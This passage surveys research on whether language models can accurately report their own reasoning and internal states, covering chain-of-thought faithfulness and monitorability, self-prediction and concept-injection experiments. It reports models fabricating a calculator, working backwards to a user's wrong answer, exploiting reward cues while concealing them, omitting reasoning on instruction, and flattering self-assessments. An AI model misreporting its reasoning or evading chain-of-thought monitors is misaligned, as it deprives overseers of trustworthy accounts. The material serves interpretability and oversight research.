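An experiment on another text supports the researchers' account of the last-digit path. Claude was completing a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the correct year was 1995. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active, although the text contained no sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998.

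Their tracing method can miss parts of a computation, so it does not rule out a carrying step. But evidence from other models also suggests that they don't use the school method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add by rotating around it. For the last digit, this works like a clock face with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9. Starting at 0, moving 6 marks and then 9 more takes the hand once around and leaves it at 5.

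The question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous. Claude's reply correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, and a person who had recalled the answer from memory might well give the same explanation. But the reply is wrong as a description of what the network did, which is what interpretability researchers want to know.

Chains of thought can go wrong in a similar way. The Anthropic researchers compared three cases in the same model. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the circuit computed the root of 64, as the written steps implied. When it required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and, as far as the researchers could tell, was guessing. In the third case, the problem multiplied the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from the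 user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing down 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

Models can also give their real reasons. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked a model which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose decreased appetite instead, so the stated reason was a real cause of its answer. But any doctor who read the case would have given the same reason, so the model could have given it without examining its own processing.

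### Why training produces such answers

A model learns to add from text that contains sums, and any internal method that produces the right digits will do. It learns to describe addition from different text, in which people explain carrying the one. This training never compares the model's description with its method, so it doesn't correct the model when the two differ.

Later training doesn't necessarily make a model's explanations match its actual reasons. People who rate a model's answers can reward an explanation for being clear and persuasive, but they cannot see the circuit behind it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often scores only the final answer, so the written steps matter only if they help the model reach it. According to Young, the Anthropic experiment found that this kind of training made models acknowledge cues somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled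 off. When a cue let models earn reward by cheating, they learned to exploit it and acknowledged it less than 2% of the time.

A transformer could still report its reasons accurately, because while it writes its explanation, its attention heads can read information stored at earlier tokens, including those where it worked out the answer. But ordinary training does little to make it use this information when a familiar human explanation is good enough. The result is a confabulation, though not necessarily a lie, since the model may have no accurate account to hide.

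People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the psychologists asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

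Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes what. In several of their experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. On this view, people are right about themselves when the real cause is plausible, and wrong when it is something odd like the position of a stocking. The preeclampsia and addition cases fit this pattern. The model's explanations may be less reliable than the shoppers', though, because they draw on ideas about human reasoning. Carrying the one, for example, is how people usually add on paper, but it is a poor guess about how a transformer adds.

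### When the working has to go on the page

There is more reason to believe a chain of thought than an explanation given afterwards, because the model may need the chain of thought to get the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from there. To solve a problem that needs more steps than the layers allow, it has to write down some of its working.

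Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 408 and then adds 59 to get 467. A researcher changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue. If it answers 477, it was using the written number. If it still answers 467, it either got the result from elsewhere or corrected the error. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models by cutting reasoning short or inserting errors. According to Young, they found that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied greatly by task.

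Even text that the model uses can be misleading about where a step came from. In the cosine example, the model may well have needed the written 0.8 to reach 4, and a test that changed the 0.8 might show this. The text would still be misleading, because the model got 0.8 from the user's suggestion, not by computing the cosine.

Chains of thought are nevertheless informative. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that an observer who reads the reasoning detects misbehaviour better than one who sees only a model's actions, and that asking the model follow-up questions helps further. Longer chains were typically more revealing. A long chain can reveal a lot about what a model is doing and still omit a particular influence on its answer, so this finding is compatible with Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which the chains that left out the cue were longer than those that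 acknowledged it.

The argument from necessity applies only to problems that a model cannot solve silently, and the range that models can solve silently grew quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this result as part of a wider weakening of the properties that make it possible to oversee models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report,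 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

An independent test supports the main finding. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which it succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved markedly on tasks that require many steps in sequence, which were thought to require writing the steps down.

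OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes silent reasoning partly to lower *perplexity*, meaning the base model predicts text better, and partly to changes in architecture. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and notes reports that Astra is a *looped* transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before it has to write anything. If the reports are right, the limit on how many steps a model can take without writing, on which the argument from necessity rests, is higher for Astra.

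OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. According to 凤凰网, recent models in AISI's tests were better than older ones at leaving out specified parts of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave out parts of their reasoning without being told to.

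A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still rely on the steps when it does write them. Its chain of thought could then be a good explanation of the answer, but the difficulty of the problem isn't enough to show that. To find out, researchers have to change one of the written steps and check whether the answer changes.

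## Does a model know things about itself that an outsider cannot learn?

A model can explain an answer correctly, as in the preeclampsia case, without any special knowledge of itself. People do seem to have such knowledge of themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to rely on observing it.

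The *privileged access hypothesis* is that language models have a similar advantage. In Li and colleagues' version, a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as one of the field's four core hypotheses, along with superposition.

If the hypothesis is false, a developer who wants to know why a model misbehaved gains nothing by asking that model instead of another one with the same records. The other model may even be better, since the developer can choose the most capable one available. If the hypothesis is true, asking the model might quickly reveal facts that an outsider could find only through long experiments, or not at all.

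### Predicting oneself and being predicted

The standard test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They give two models the same record of how one of them behaves, then check whether that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model can predict it.

For example, the researchers ask Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and record its answer, "Togo". They turn this into a hypothetical question: if someone gave you that list, what would be the second character of your response? The correct answer is "o". The question is about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. The researchers fine-tune Llama and GPT-4o on 30,000 such examples each, all about Llama. Both models then predict properties of Llama's answers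 to new kinds of prompt, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | Accuracy of another trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points below its own |

Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, so a difference in ability can't explain both results. GPT-3.5, in the last row, more than doubled its accuracy with training but had almost no advantage over an outsider, so improvement after training is not in itself evidence of privileged access.

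The self-trained models also estimated the probabilities of their possible answers more accurately. In one test, self-prediction training reduced the average error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while an outside model trained on the same facts reached only 21.3. This is surprising because the training examples contained only single answers, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

To test whether the models had simply memorised a description of themselves, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's answers, including those to prompts outside the new training data. The new data contained no hypothetical questions. On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference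 was large for yes-or-no questions about ethical stance, such as whether the answer favoured wealth (76.0% against 24.0%), and small for the answer's third character (24.9% against 18.3%).

The advantage was limited. When models had to predict their own long responses, such as film reviews, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o could not reliably predict even the third word of its own output. Training models to predict themselves also did not improve related abilities, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

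### Running the same computation again

A model could predict its own output without knowing anything about itself in the ordinary sense. Suppose a researcher asks it for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The model might compute the continuation, "Fuji", in its earlier layers as usual, then extract the "u" in later layers. Binder and colleagues call this *self-simulation* and propose it as the likely mechanism. It would explain why models can make such predictions about a word or two but not about a film review, which a model cannot compose internally before producing its first token.

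A commenter on Binder and colleagues' LessWrong post thought the result unsurprising because a hypothetical question is close to a rephrasing of the original one, so the same network will naturally treat the two alike. The commenter compared it to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models might well resemble each other more than either resembles the logistic models, but that would not make linear regression introspective.

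The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't rule out self-simulation, because a retrained network that simulates itself will simulate its new behaviour. Binder and colleagues count self-simulation as introspection, since an outsider cannot run Llama's computation inside its own network. But they acknowledge that anyone with access to Llama can give it the original prompt and read the answer, which is easier and more accurate than asking for a prediction. For self-knowledge to be useful, a model would have to report something that a single run does not reveal.

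The choice of outsider also matters. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data, so each may be better at predicting different habits. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with closely related ones, including versions of the same model trained from a different random start. The study tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training.

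They chose grammar because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives a direct measure of its preference between, say, "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps":

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

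The models usually gave the right answer, but the correlation between their replies and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Their replies matched the probabilities of close relatives about equally well. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. Word prediction gave the same result, even on strings of random words, where the models had no correct answer to agree on.

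Controlling for similarity makes this a demanding test. If a model did consult its own probabilities, its replies would match them better than another model's only to the extent that the two models differed, and the control could remove that gap. But even without the control, models' replies did not clearly match their own probabilities better than those of closely related models. The result does not contradict *Looking Inward*, whose models predicted themselves poorly before they were trained to do so. Song, Mahowald and Hu allow that larger, closed models might do better.

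Later comparisons have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more helpful for predicting their behaviour, even when the replacements came from stronger models. All the replacements came from other model families, though, so some of the advantage could be due to how different those models were. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other model did. Li and colleagues, however, found that models had an advantage in explaining their own features and the outcomes of activation patching.

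### Traits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested a more general kind of self-knowledge. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without describing the behaviour in words. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models could then describe their attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". Models that had learned to write insecure code also said that their code was insecure. No examples of their behaviour appeared in the conversation, so the models were not inferring the trait from it.

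A related experiment suggests that such descriptions can change as a model changes. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in GPT-4.1 models and then reversed it with further training. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful when they were misaligned than before the fine-tuning or after the realignment.

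*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats Betley's result as a case of privileged access, but there are simpler explanations. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the original training text may already have linked unsafe code with people's descriptions of writing dangerous code, so fine-tuning on the code would make those descriptions more likely too. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce the effect, and that adding a single vector to its activations reproduces the behaviour. The model could be detecting the change and reporting it, or a single shift towards "risky" could be affecting both the model's choices and the words it uses about itself.

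It is harder to explain detailed numerical reports this way. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who chooses between condos. Each cared about five attributes, with a random weight from −100 to +100 for each, and chose the option with the higher score:

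score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The a's are an option's values on the five attributes, and the w's are the weights. For an example with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models were given 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

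After fine-tuning the models, the researchers had them make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weight each model gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
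| The model with the new preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to give correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The best figure reported for people is about 0.80.

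The models could not have produced these reports by running a choice again, because countless combinations of weights would lead to choosing the brighter condo, and the models had no earlier choices in their context. But fine-tuning may have taught the models both to choose by certain weights and to state suitable ones, without the statements drawing on whatever drives the choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting.

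The experiment doesn't show that the weights were hidden from outsiders either, since the researchers estimated them from the models' choices. An outsider might not even need to see any choices to guess the preferences that the models already had. Many models would probably make similar guesses about what Jean Valjean looks for in a cereal, and Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the reports with another model's guesses.

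### What should count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lightweight definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They do not require the model to have better access to that state or mechanism than an outsider has, because on some theories people understand themselves by the same means they use to understand others.

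Comșa and Shanahan illustrate this with two examples from Google's Gemini. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have read it aloud, and they conclude that the account imitates how human writers talk. In the other, they asked Gemini whether its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token from its predictions, was high or low. A high temperature makes the text more erratic, so Gemini could infer the setting from its own text. They accept a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the text, which affected the answer.

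Song and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature, and the patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The patient has not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

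They then showed that Gemini and GPT models could tell little about their own temperature. They asked four models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, they compared how well a model judged its own temperature with how well other models judged it from the same sentences. The model did no better than the others, and none did better than chance.

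This is good evidence against the temperature example, but weak evidence against introspection in general. The temperature setting is applied to the last layer's output scores, so the network has no direct access to it. A model might still be able to report something that its activations do represent.

Under the stricter definition, whether Llama has privileged access through self-simulation also depends on whether the outsider may run Llama. Song and colleagues cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, but an outsider who runs the model on the original prompt gets the answer more reliably and with no more computation.

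In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. Everything a transformer does depends on its internal states. It uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, for example, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh et al. require a *second-order* representation, meaning one that is about another of the model's representations. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory as well as use them. Self-simulation depends on the model's internal states but doesn't require a second-order representation.

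An experiment can use labels from inside a network without testing whether the model has access to its internals. In work by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences labelled according to its own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict some of these labels as well as the model did, using only the vectors for the input words before any layer had processed them. Other labels came from a classifier that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to detect ethical violations in the model's activations. Singh and colleagues shuffled that classifier's training labels, so the labels it produced no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then dropped almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The model had probably been sorting sentences by their content. Adding a known concept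 to a model's activations avoids this problem, because the concept need not appear in the text.

### From one answer to a tendency

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how it tends to behave, such as whether it would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well 12 models knew their own tendencies, using nine sets of behavioural tests. For sycophancy, or undue deference to the user, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the real rates.

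The average correlation between a model's predictions and its own behaviour was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it could see the exact test questions. But asking for the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about *themselves* gave 0.35. Models' predictions fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Larger models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

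These results would mean little if all models behaved alike. On general knowledge questions they nearly did, and they did badly on the same subjects. But in other tests, such as whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was much more for it to know about itself. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers, with models predicting lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

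Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the self-prediction training from *Looking Inward* on four models. The training worked well for predicting single answers, but it hardly changed the models' knowledge of their tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy at predicting a property of one answer | Correlation when predicting tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% to 73.6% | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% to 70.2% | 0.13 to 0.20 |
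| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% to 64.7% | 0.03 to −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% to 71.4% | 0.02 to 0.04 |

Training on the tendencies themselves helped in some cases, but the gains did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could be partly describing how it behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for the difference. When a model processes a prompt, its activations represent the answer it is about to give, and training can teach it to report a property of that answer. But its activations on a single prompt may not represent how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, in which case training could only teach it that rate as a separate fact. They propose testing this by training a simple classifier to predict a model's rates from its activations. If the classifier succeeded, the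 information would be present and the model would be failing to report it.

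## Can a model notice and report its own internal states?

To check a model's report about its own activations, a researcher has to know what those activations contain. In *concept injection*, the researcher puts a known concept into them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and most later experiments on the question have used a version of it.

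### Injecting a concept

Suppose the concept is bread. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and saves the activation at one layer, just before the model starts its reply. Repeating this with many other words and subtracting their average leaves what is particular to bread:

bread vector = activation for "Tell me about bread" − average activation for other words

The researcher then starts a new conversation that doesn't mention bread. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

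new activation = ordinary activation + strength × bread vector

Control runs use the same text with nothing added. A second model reads the answers and records whether the first model claimed to detect a thought and whether it named the right concept. Lindsey counted a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the thought from the word "bread" in its own reply.

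At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and neither claimed to detect anything in 100 control runs. When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". The model correctly detected and named the concept, but Lindsey warns that it may make up the rest of such descriptions.

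The success rate for Opus 4.1 peaked sharply for injections about two thirds of the way through the network. Weak injections usually produced a denial. With strong injections, the concept dominated the answer, so a model injected with "vegetables" replied that fruits and vegetables are good for it. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied detecting an injected thought but mentioned the concept in its denial, as when a model injected with "ocean" added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

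An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Victor Godet found that injections into Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much on questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the introspection question, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Godet later found that a model could still detect injections at better than chance on a task that didn't involve a yes-or-no answer.

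### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey proposes that a model's description of its internal state counts as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 fails here.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating a sentence from its training.
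- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread could infer from its own replies that something is steering it.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact that it is in this state before it reports it.

Lindsey adds metacognitive representation because a model's report can be accurate, grounded and internal even if the model had no representation of its own state before it made the report. For example, suppose a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the push made that the most likely next word.

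Asking *whether* there is an injected thought makes this shortcut harder. The bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the sentence "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so some further step has to link them. That link could still be shallow, since claiming to detect a thought lets the model go on to talk about bread. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. This is indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, and Lindsey did not look for the representation itself.

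### "Did you mean to say that?"

In another experiment, Lindsey never mentioned injected thoughts to Claude. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" as Claude's answer, a technique called *prefilling*. When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, Claude usually apologised and called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the bread vector added over the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept did not reduce apologies as much, and injecting bread only after the prefilled answer had no comparable effect. The model must therefore have used its activations from before the word appeared, as well as the text, to judge whether it had meant the word.

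This effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network, not two thirds of the way through, so Claude probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The experiment also shows how a grounded report can mislead. Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations, as it should, but it was wrong because someone had tampered with them.

### A default "no", and what overrides it

Lindsey's experiments did not establish how models detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, which detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false positives.

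When Gemma is asked the question, certain features in its later layers push the answer towards "no". Macar and colleagues call these features *gates*. An injected concept activates many other features, which they call *evidence carriers*, in the layers just after the injection. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to generic things like interjections. Each slightly suppresses the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model reports a thought instead of giving its default "no".

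Macar and colleagues tested each part of this account by intervening on the model. Returning the top gates to the values they take without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model claim to detect one in up to 25.1% of cases. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activation.

They also addressed the suspicion that some concept vectors just happen to point towards "yes". For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors and then the reverse of that difference. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction. The suspicion is still partly right, because a single direction explains a substantial part of why Gemma detects some concepts more often than others.

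The ability appears during a particular stage of training. A version of Gemma that had not been trained for chat claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of runs, whether or not there was one. To find out what changes this, Macar and colleagues further trained a version of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B that had only learned to imitate example answers, using several methods. In *preference training*, the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to favour the better one.

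| Further training of OLMo | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 points |
| Preference training | +14.4 points |
| Preference training with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Preference training with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The contrast between better and worse answers matters much more than their topic, since leaving out any one topic made little difference. Nobody yet knows why learning which answers people prefer helps a model tell whether someone has altered its activations.

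Training may also suppress this ability. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this denial hides real detections. When they removed the direction in Gemma that drives refusals, detection at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. But the model both detected the concept and named it correctly in only 24.1% of cases. They got better results by training a single vector and adding it on every run, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false positives. So a model's denial is weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

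### A signal that disappears before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model's activations contain and what it reports. They injected a concept vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector, asked the model about the injection, and measured the probability it gave to "yes". The model could answer correctly only by using intermediate results stored from the earlier tokens.

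With a bare question, the injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones, rejected claims that the model cannot introspect, and summarised Lindsey's findings. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length, or an essay on human introspection, helped much less with this version of the question.

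Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which takes an activation from an earlier layer and converts it into word scores the way the network does at its final step. With an injection, "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few, so someone who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the signal.

Two results give reason for caution. The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In Qwen, injections barely affected answers to clear-cut questions, but they shifted answers by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, those answers shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. The injection may partly be making the model less confident, which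 would affect any answer it was unsure of.

### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Detecting an injection is different from naming the injected concept. If a researcher adds a bread vector in a late layer, the model can unsurprisingly produce the word "bread". Macar and colleagues found that the two abilities rely on largely separate mechanisms. When they disabled the gates, Gemma rarely reported an injected thought. But if they started its reply with a claim to have detected one, it could still name the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before they disabled the gates.

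Conversely, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that open models can detect an injection but name the wrong concept, often a common word. They argue that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model can tell that something has changed but not what. They also propose that a model may infer the change from its input, because an injection alters which words the model expects and so makes ordinary text look improbable. According to Macar and colleagues' account of the work, this inference explains some of the detections but not all.

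Asking *where* an injection occurred avoids both the bias towards "yes" and the need to name a concept. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue. The table averages six ways of labelling the words.

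| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10% accuracy. The averages somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues first selected the concepts that worked best, and because Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the clean runs when the digits used as labels were in random order. But with random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below chance, so the models were not merely reacting to the size of the disturbance.

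In all three models, two small groups of attention heads account for much of the ability to report an injection's position. A set of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer help to select which. Zou and colleagues separated these roles by patching. They took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at, say, word 3, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at word 7. The models then answered "7" in roughly 38–40% of cases and "3" in 3–5%. When the models located a concept well, the gate heads' queries and attention were better aligned with the changes that the concept made to the heads' inputs. Those changes were not much larger than the changes from other concepts.

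A model may be able to locate an injection without being able to inspect anything else about its processing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations over one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, against a chance rate of 11.1%. A strong injection therefore leaves a trace that the architecture carries forward even without training, though the classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the same trace.

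### Tampering, or just something odd?

In an ordinary injection experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same runs. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which only the text was unusual. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but the researchers did not alter its activations.

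Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injection" and "nothing", with very few false positives on ordinary prompts. But they also often classified the gaslight prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma-3-27B also failed this version. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used because outsiders had no access to them.

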